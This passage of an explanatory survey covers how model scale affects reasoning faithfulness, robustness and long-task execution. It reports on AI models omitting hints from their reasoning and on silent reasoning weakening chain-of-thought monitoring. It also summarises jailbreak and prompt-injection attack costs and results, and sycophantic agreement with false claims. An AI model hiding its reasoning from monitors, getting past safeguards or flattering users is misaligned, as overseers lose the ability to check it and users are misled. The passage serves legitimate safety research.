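| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.1 billion | 84.9% | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 billion | 81.0% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 68.3% | 19.6% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9 billion | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7 billion | 56.9% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 56.3% | 43.7% |

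Across all 12 models, size accounts for only 7% of the variation in disclosure. Two models with 32 billion parameters differ by almost 25 percentage points, so something other than size must matter a great deal. But 12 models are too few to rule out a fairly strong effect of size, and the result also depends on how size is measured. GPT-OSS-120B is the smallest model by active parameters, but would be among the largest by total parameters, which its name puts at 120 billion. The larger OLMo model also does much better than the smaller one, although it belongs to a later version of the series and its training may differ too.

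The last column qualifies the high scores. In 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong option suggested by a hint, the working text and the visible answer diverged 55.4% of the time, typically because the hint appeared in the working but not in the answer. The three models that disclose most in the table also diverge most, so someone who reads only their answers will usually not learn about the hint. A model that mentions the hint in neither place has no divergence, so low divergence doesn't show that a model is candid.

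Disclosure rates also don't show how often a model follows a hint. In the same data, the number of influenced cases ranged from 565 for MiniMax-M2.5 to 1,324 for Qwen3.5-27B. A model that seldom follows hints can have a low disclosure rate and still give few misleading explanations.

Training could explain why models of equal size differ this much. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a stage of post-training that rewards mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative, and in all three cases a reader could then learn more about the model's behaviour from its reasoning. In models without such damage, the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer. These improvements required no increase in model size. But the reward doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because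 reasoning can carry information about an answer without having caused it, for example by stating the answer in the first line.

### Working without written steps

Models can also do increasingly more without writing down their reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in text before answering. They measured a question's difficulty by how long a person needs to answer it, then estimated the difficulty at which each model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes. The figure doubled roughly every 373 days as newer models came out (confidence interval 167 to 691 days). Another model estimated some of the human times, but the trend was much the same when the researchers kept only questions with measured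 times.

Ward and colleagues compare this with software tasks on which models are allowed to reason in writing, where the length of the tasks models could complete doubled about every 182 days. In a year, the tasks models could do silently became about twice as long, while those they could do with written reasoning became about four times as long. The two trends come from different tasks, but they suggest that models came to depend more on written steps for their longest work, even as they needed them less for short questions.

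A model's ability to reason without written steps is closely tied to its training loss. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining do this better. Perplexity falls with the loss, so as scaling lowers the loss, models need the written steps less. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent, but calls the ability to reason without written steps an imperfect proxy for how hard they are to monitor.

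Tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, suggest the same. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

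An increase of that size would take nearly three years on the trend Ward and colleagues measured. The comparison is loose, because their benchmarks cover much more than competition mathematics, but the jump is large enough to suggest a cause besides scale. According to draganover, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a design that passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing a token, so it can do more computation per token without more parameters. OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning, so the figure for GPT-6 Astra can't be credited to scale alone.

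### Telling ability from concealment

This doesn't make the larger models less honest, just as a person who multiplies 12 by 5/6 in their head and then writes out the working for a colleague isn't deceiving them. Ward and colleagues make the same reservation about their results, which measure how much a model could work out without writing it down rather than how much it does. They note that some models write out reasoning they don't need.

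Most of the tests can't separate the two, because each has a harmless explanation for the result that counts against the model.

| Test | Result that suggests unfaithful reasoning | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning off | The answer stays the same | The model can solve the problem without it |
| Replace the steps with filler | The answer stays right | The same |
| Plant a mistake in a step | The answer ignores the mistake | The model noticed the mistake and corrected it |
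| Plant a hint | The answer follows the hint and the reasoning doesn't mention it | The model would have chosen that option anyway |

Harder problems rule out the first two explanations. If a model reliably solves a problem when it writes out its reasoning but always fails when it must answer immediately, its ability to work silently can't account for the success. A fair comparison of small and large models would require giving each one problems slightly too hard for it to solve without written reasoning, which no fixed set of school arithmetic problems can do. When a mistake has been planted in the reasoning, a researcher can check whether the model wrote down the correction. A model that writes "4/6" and then answers $10 without comment has left something out of its written reasoning.

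The hint test comes closest to separating ability from incomplete reporting, as long as the researcher also runs each question without the hint. Suppose a model picks option C on 10 of 100 questions without a hint and on 40 with a hint pointing to C, and mentions the hint in 24 of those 40 cases. Its disclosure rate appears to be 60%. But it might have picked C in 10 of the 40 cases anyway. If it didn't mention the hint in any of those 10, it disclosed the hint in 24 of the 30 cases where the hint changed its answer, or 80%. More capable models answer more questions correctly without help, so this correction can differ between a small model and a large one.

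Even a careful hint test can show only that a model's explanation is incomplete, not that the model is deliberately concealing its reasons. The hint may have changed the answer without the network representing that influence in any form it could report. Showing deliberate concealment would take separate evidence, such as a model that leaves out the hint only when the context suggests someone will read its reasoning.

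## Does scale make models more robust?

A robust model keeps its performance when its input changes. Someone may add a professor's opinion to a question, reword it, use a variety of English that is rare in the training text, insist on something false, or search for an input that makes the model fail. Larger models handle reworded questions better, mostly because they answer the original questions better. Size alone gives little reliable protection against a determined attacker.

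### Rewording the question

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) tested whether models can still solve school arithmetic problems after small changes. The team turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with 50 sets of names and numbers, so the steps to the answer stayed the same. Other versions added two conditions or an irrelevant remark. In one problem with an irrelevant remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, five of which are a bit small. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

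The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and for two OpenAI models.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 54.0% | 59.9% | 95.5% | 84.3% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 13.0% | 20.9% | 58.2% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 8.0% | 11.7% | 36.6% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 36.9% |
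| o1-preview | 4.0% | 7.3% | 6.0% | 22.6% |

From the smallest to the largest Gemma model, the failure rate falls by 80% with new names and numbers, but by only 17% with an irrelevant remark. The second failure clearly lags behind the first in the same models. This doesn't show an error floor, because a rate that starts near 100% often falls slowly at first, as the calculation for long tasks showed. The two OpenAI models did much better, though they differ from Gemma in far more than size.

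Mirzadeh and colleagues saw the drops as evidence that models imitate solutions from their training text instead of reasoning formally. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models on new names and numbers, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and correcting for this removed the effect in four of the eight models, so part of the apparent reasoning failure was difficulty with arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their drops would not be significant under the assumptions of an earlier critique.

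All eight affected models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, but only two of the 20 models are larger, so this is weak evidence that the weakness disappears with size. The retest left out the irrelevant remarks, so it doesn't weaken the kiwi result.

Newer models still lose a little accuracy on the same kind of test. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 model configurations and found that new names and numbers lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5 lost 1.3 points and GPT-5.1 lost 5.2, both with a medium reasoning setting. The models solved about 97% of the original problems, so a drop of 2.4 points nearly doubles the failure rate. Size made no clear difference. GPT-4.1 lost 3.3 points and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini lost 2.4, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.1 and the smaller Flash-Lite lost 0.5.

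Singh and colleagues then changed the problems' stories but kept the numbers and answers. In one shopping problem, they replaced "$11 in change" from $1,100 with "1% of her money", which adds a conversion step. When they rewrote the versions that already had new names and numbers, the average drop reached 8.3 points. That figure exaggerates the weakness because they discarded many rewrites that three other models had all solved.

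Some of the drop in performance on rewritten questions probably reflects inflated scores on the originals. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and models may have memorized its problems. A model that has memorized the original wording can look fragile when the questions are rewritten, even if its ability is unchanged. When Singh and colleagues rewrote questions from a dataset published in November 2025, performance did not drop.

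Irrelevant remarks also disrupt models much less than they used to. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when distractions were added. The stronger models coped with most changes of format and wording. Smaller models are still weaker on simple text procedures. Kelly and colleagues found that the smallest, fastest models from three companies made 111 of the 132 errors on these tasks.

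Typing errors still lower a recent model's accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 97% of GSM8K problems in clean text, 93% with keyboard slips and 82% with swapped letters. When the model reasoned at length first, the figures were 96%, 87% and 73%. The paper concludes that reasoning makes the damage worse. Each condition had 100 problems, so the difference between the two modes on this test could be chance, but the fall from 96% to 73% is too large to be chance.

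### Unfamiliar subjects and speakers

A model's average loss can fall while some subjects or groups of speakers benefit less than others. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured this by fitting the ratio of two error rates. Suppose that the error on a reference group and on another group each fall as a power law in training compute C, with exponents b_ref and b_group. Their ratio is then also a power law,

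G = E_group / E_ref = g × C^(b_ref − b_group)

where g sets the initial gap. If the other group improves faster, the exponent is negative and the gap narrows. If it improves more slowly, the gap widens, even though both errors are falling.

The researchers trained 255 models, 85 on each of three text collections, with between 10^18 and 10^20 training operations. For the Nemotron collection, the loss on MMLU's science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over that range, and the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to about 1.61. The ratio of humanities loss to science and mathematics loss therefore fell from 1.29 to 1.03. This means the ratio is proportional to computing power raised to an exponent of about −0.05, so each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the ratio by about 0.89.

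MMLU scores were hard to predict in the studies of downstream tasks. Held and colleagues got a smoother trend by measuring the probability of an option's letter and full text together, instead of the letter alone.

The comparison of English varieties used the written part of an international collection with samples from ten countries and regions. US English was the reference.

| Group and reference | Change in the gap as computing power grows |
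|---|---|
| Humanities, against science and mathematics | Narrows over the whole range: from 29% to under 5%, 21% to 12%, or 21% to 4%, depending on the training text |
| Canadian English, against US English | Narrows by 0.3 to 0.5 points per tenfold increase |
| Singaporean English, against US English | Almost constant |
| Nigerian English, against US English | Widens by 0.3 to 0.8 points per tenfold increase |
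| Sri Lankan English, against US English | Widens by 0.5 to 0.9 points per tenfold increase |

The loss fell for every variety of English, but it fell faster for varieties with more English speakers online, probably because those speakers wrote more of the training text. The correlation was 0.82 to 0.84, though across only ten varieties. Enlarging only the network shifted the gaps between varieties, whereas adding only training text improved all varieties together and left the gaps the same.

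The gap with US English widens slowly. Even at 0.9 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a thousandfold increase would add less than 3 points. The models are also tiny by current standards, since the largest runs used about a six-thousandth of Chinchilla's computing power. Held and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has properly studied how such differences in loss affect a model's usefulness to the people concerned.

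The same method gave mixed results when applied to written answers that express risky attitudes. Models trained with more computing power gave more probability to answers in favour of self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication, but the same or lower probability to answers in favour of scheming or resisting correction. These were base models, so the trends don't show how an assistant behaves after post-training.

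### Pressure from the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or reinforce their beliefs even when the users are wrong. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, explains that it may come partly from training that rewards answers people find agreeable. If so, there is no direct reason to expect a lower pretraining loss to remove it.

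Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested seven models with 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants". They repeated each statement 50 times in one conversation, which gave 5,000 responses per model. Annotators then judged whether each response affirmed the falsehood. GPT-3.5 did so in 12.3% of its responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%, or four responses. The other four models stayed below 1.5%.

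GPT-3.5 affirmed more of the 100 statements when the questions were repeated, going from 3 the first time to 18 the fiftieth time. In some conversations it repeatedly switched between accepting and rejecting the same statement. A test that asks each question once would have missed most of this weakness.

According to the University of Arizona press release *Study*, all seven models gave way more easily on obscure topics. Obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations. This suggests that a model is less likely to give way on a fact that appeared often in its training text, which would give larger and better-trained models an advantage. But Ahmed and colleagues found with outdated documents that models can give way even on facts they have learned.

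A second experiment used a sequence of 33 increasingly forceful prompts, from mild disagreement to insults. DeepSeek-R1 seemed the easiest to persuade, but mainly because it often replied with sarcasm that the annotators couldn't interpret reliably. When models were shown their own false answers in a new conversation, four models corrected all of theirs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had only four false answers to correct.

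The study can't isolate the effect of scale. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini were both below 1.5%, and the much worse GPT-3.5 is from an earlier generation and was trained differently. None of the seven models is current, so the rates don't show how often chatbots in late 2026 give in.

### How an attacker turns a rare failure into a likely one

People who reword a question or repeat a false claim aren't usually trying to find the model's weakest point. An attacker is, and this changes what a tester has to measure. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, state the difference with two training objectives. Ordinary training looks for a model f that minimizes the average loss over inputs x and right answers y:

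E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Adversarial training, which includes attacked examples, minimizes

E[ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

where T is a set of changes to the input that leave the right answer the same. For each input, only the change that harms the model most counts. Average loss can keep falling while this maximum stays high, because a damaging phrasing that hardly anyone writes has almost no weight in the average.

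If a random phrasing of a request makes a model fail with probability q, an attacker who tries k independent phrasings succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Average failure rate (q) | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

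Reducing the average failure rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, makes ordinary users much safer. But an attacker can get the same chance of success by making a hundred times as many attempts, which may take little effort if a program makes them. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they often need fewer attempts than that. It is therefore useful to measure how much effort an attacker needs to succeed, as well as how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds.

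Adversarial training addresses the worst case directly, but it needs more computing power than ordinary training. Developers also have to guess which changes attackers will use, and a model can remain vulnerable to changes they leave out of T.

### Model size and the cost of attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested how model size affects both attack and defense, using Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The attack success rate is the share of examples a model classified correctly before an attack and wrongly after it, so it doesn't count errors that small models already made without an attack.

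Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Larger Qwen models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack, but they had already been through safety training, so the improvement can't be attributed to size alone.

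Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which models with more pretraining compute were less robust on tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules.

Adversarial training improved robustness much more dependably. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power, because they use more to process each example. Their robustness also carried over better to a slightly different attack. No model of any size was reliably robust against a more strongly altered version.

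The attackers' success rose smoothly with the computing power they spent, so Howe and colleagues could compare the two sides. Let D be the defender's spending on adversarial training and A the attacker's spending needed to keep success at 2%. On logarithmic axes the relation was close to a straight line, which means that

A = a × D^s

and the slope s was below 1 for every model size. With an invented slope of 0.7, a defender who doubles D forces the attacker to spend only 1.6 times as much. After ten doublings the defender spends 1,024 times as much as at first and the attacker 128 times. At any fixed model size, the attacker therefore gains when both sides keep doubling their spending.

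Larger models shifted the balance of compute between attack and defence in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks could eventually require more compute than defence if the shift continues. This projection is based on classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters and assumes that attackers don't find better methods.

Attacking a larger model also takes more compute because each attempt requires running the model, and a larger model takes more operations to run. Attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers of attempts, so most of the extra compute came from the additional operations per attempt. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) similarly found that larger Qwen2.5 models, among those with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, took more compute to attack without an equivalent improvement in resistance to jailbreaks.

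### More computing power for each answer

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model that reasons for longer is harder to attack. They varied the amount of reasoning in o1-preview and o1-mini, and gave the models no adversarial training for these tasks. In one group of tasks, the model had to solve a math problem while an attacker who controlled part of the input tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate of the attacks usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained hostile instructions.

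Robustness didn't always improve steadily with more reasoning. If the attacker wanted a complicated wrong answer, such as seven times the right one, a model with very little reasoning sometimes couldn't follow the attacker's pattern. A little more reasoning then made the attack more successful, before further reasoning made it fail. This may explain some inverse scaling in robustness.

On one set of harmful requests, the researchers tried 35 known jailbreaks for each request and averaged the quality of the worst 10% of the responses. This score is closer to the worst case than an ordinary average, and it also improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

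Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. When an attack worked at one level, the team tried it at the others.

| Level of reasoning | Average attempts per success | Chance of success per attempt | Attacks from other levels that also worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 11.0 | 9.1% | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4% | 21% |
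| 4 | 15.9 | 6.3% | 20% |
| 5 (most) | 22.6 | 4.4% | 19% |

The chance of success per attempt roughly halved from the lowest to the highest level, but a tester still succeeded after about 23 tries on average. Each average is based on 20 successful attacks, so the small differences between the middle levels mean little.

Reasoning helped least where the rules were unclear. An attacking program that could freely rephrase harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts, however much computing power the model used to reason. Zaremba and colleagues explain that the program often found a version that no longer clearly broke the rules, though the answer could still help someone do harm. More computing power helps a model apply a clear rule, but it can't settle what an ambiguous rule should mean.

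*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models also became more robust when they reasoned for longer. But if an attacker could see the reasoning steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, for instance through adversarial training, and that model size doesn't explain this pattern.

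Current models still differ greatly in how much it costs to defeat their safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI, the research group where most of Howe's team worked, estimated the cost of finding a method that reliably defeats the safeguards of each of four leading models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, and Grok 4.5's weakest area failed for $24. The testers found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That is a lower limit on the cost of the attacks they tried, and a better-funded attacker might still find one that works.

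## Do larger models plan and carry out long tasks better?

One bad step can spoil a long task. A model may choose the wrong steps or put them in the wrong order, which is a failure of planning. Or it may have a good plan and make a mistake while carrying it out, which is a failure of execution. Several well-known tests mix the two, which causes much of the disagreement about their results.

### Planning with blocks

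*PlanBench* (2022) is a collection of planning tests, many of them set in Blocksworld, where a model has to rearrange blocks on a table. It can pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it from one, and it can hold only one block at a time. In a problem from *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), block 3 sits on block 1, block 1 sits on block 4, and block 2 is on the table. The goal is to have block 2 on block 4 and block 3 on block 1. The shortest plan takes eight actions:

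1. Unstack block 3 from block 1 and put it on the table.
2. Unstack block 1 from block 4 and put it on the table.
3. Pick up block 2 and stack it on block 4.
4. Pick up block 3 and stack it on block 1.

Block 3 starts in its goal position, but block 4 is at the bottom of the same pile, so any solution has to move block 3 temporarily. The solver has to look ahead to see this.

A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules but replaces the names with unrelated words, so "pick up" might become "attack". A third version uses random names. The problems are logically identical, but a model can no longer rely on having read about stacking blocks.

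Early models did badly even on the plain version of Blocksworld. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3, the open model BLOOM and InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions. Most of the problems needed at most eight actions, and none had more than five blocks. All three performed poorly, though InstructGPT did best. GPT-4 also fell short on most of the Blocksworld tests in *PlanBench*.

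*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that standard models had done uniformly poorly on the disguised problems since the benchmark appeared. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better but still failed most of them. It solved 247 of 600 disguised problems after seeing one example, and 224 of 600 with random names and no example, taking an average of 82 and 111 seconds per problem respectively. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all of them in about a quarter of a second each. Disguised names make no difference to such a program because it uses only the rules. These results are for a 2024 model and don't show how well the models of late 2026 plan.

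A model can fail a planning test for reasons other than poor planning. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) found that models often got the starting position of the blocks wrong. Its remedy was to have the model briefly summarize the position first, then write down the new position as it planned each step. Losing track of the blocks is closer to a failure of execution than of planning.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

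The same confusion was central to a much larger argument in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers, stacked blocks and river crossings. They compared reasoning models with their standard counterparts, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3.

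The standard models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning delays the collapse but has the same fundamental limits.

The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy on the whole puzzle can fall sharply as disks are added even if accuracy per move stays the same. The Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. Suppose a model uses the correct method but makes an error on one move in 1,000 and never corrects it. By the p^n rule for tasks in which every step must be right, it solves the puzzle 77% of the time with 8 disks (255 moves), 36% with 10 disks (1,023 moves), and under 2% with 12 disks (4,095 moves).

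*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose acknowledgments credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, raised two further objections. Some solutions were too long for the model to write out. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks would take more than 300,000 tokens. Other puzzles had no solution, so a model could score zero without making a mistake. The reply also pointed out that a long solution isn't necessarily a hard one, and recommended accepting answers in other forms, such as a short program that prints the moves. Such a program would show that a model understands the method, even if it can't write out thousands of moves without an error.

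These objections show that the collapse doesn't prove the models are unable to reason, but the failures are still real. An output limit can't explain a failure on a puzzle whose solution fits within it, and a user who needs the full list of moves still gets a wrong one. The objections also don't undermine the finding that reasoning helps most at medium difficulty. How execution improves with scale remained an open question, and answering it requires a test that involves no planning.

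### Small gains per step, large gains in length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues built such a test, and used it to make the strongest case against the view that larger models bring diminishing returns. Their argument, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), begins with the p^n rule read backwards. If p is the accuracy per step and the model never repairs a mistake, setting p^H equal to a required success rate s and solving for H, the number of steps, gives

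H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete tasks ten times as long, though the gain of less than one percentage point looks negligible on a test of single steps. To double the length from 64 to 128 steps, accuracy per step has to rise from 98.9% to 99.5%, and the next doubling needs only another 0.3 points. Task length can therefore grow exponentially over time while gains in accuracy per step keep shrinking.

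The argument is sound, but how much scale helps depends on how fast the error rate per step falls, which only experiments can settle. When errors are rare, the length of task a model completes half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so a task ten times as long requires a tenth of the error rate. If the error rate falls as a power law in computing power with an exponent of 0.3, ten times the computing power doubles the length. With an exponent of 0.1, it adds only 26%. If one step in 1,000 went wrong however large the model was, no amount of scale would raise the length above 693 steps.

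In the main experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the first two words were "river" (34) and "chair" (−12), the correct totals would be 34 and 22. The prompt contained the plan and all the necessary knowledge. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told the models to answer without reasoning first.

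All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, the largest Qwen3 model, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models kept the running total correct for many more turns, and the benefit did not appear to shrink with size, although Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

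This is good evidence that size itself helps execution, because models within a family differ less than successive commercial products do, and knowing more facts didn't help the larger models here. One possible explanation is that larger networks contain redundant circuits whose errors cancel out. But imitating this redundancy by sampling several answers and combining them didn't produce a comparable gain.

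### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula assumes that a model is equally accurate at every step, but in this experiment accuracy fell with each successive stretch of turns. This might be entirely because longer conversations are harder to process. To check, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a set that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

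When the history contained no errors, larger models did better, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100, so scale had largely solved the problem of length. But the more errors the history contained, the more new ones every model made, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. It follows naturally from pretraining, which rewards a model for continuing a text in the way it began. If a column of figures is full of mistakes, there is probably another mistake further down, and a better predictor will pick up that pattern at least as well as a worse one.

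Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 when the whole history was wrong as when it was right if they reasoned before each answer. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a plausible continuation. The setup also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, which left less for them to imitate. Deleting old turns helped standard models too, but asking a model to check its own answers didn't remove the effect.

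Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. The team measured the most words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no standard model managed more than six, not even Kimi K2 with about a trillion parameters. R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per step |
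|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

The last column is calculated from the formula and is only a rough guide, because a model can add numbers in groups instead of one after another. All four models date from 2025. A simple program would do the same sums without errors. Sinha and colleagues present success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in general. Real tasks allow many actions, have more than one good plan, and often let a model notice a mistake and undo it. But the researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including household tasks in a simulated home and shopping on a simulated website.

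### Measuring tasks in human working time

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks in their fields, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to estimate the time. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

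A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the horizon doesn't cover everything a person can do in two hours. The human times are also closer to those of a new freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project.

The table gives horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the task set to 228. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

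| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Counting only models since 2023, it doubled every 131 days. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that forecast much too cautious.

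The test can no longer reliably measure the best models. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take humans eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

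Two reanalyses show that the doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% across different ways of treating uncertainty in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

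*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily as the time a task takes humans multiplies. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes progress beyond 30 minutes more impressive and some of the earlier progress less so.

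None of this isolates scale, because the models in the table also differ in training, tools and test-time compute.

### A half-life for AI agents

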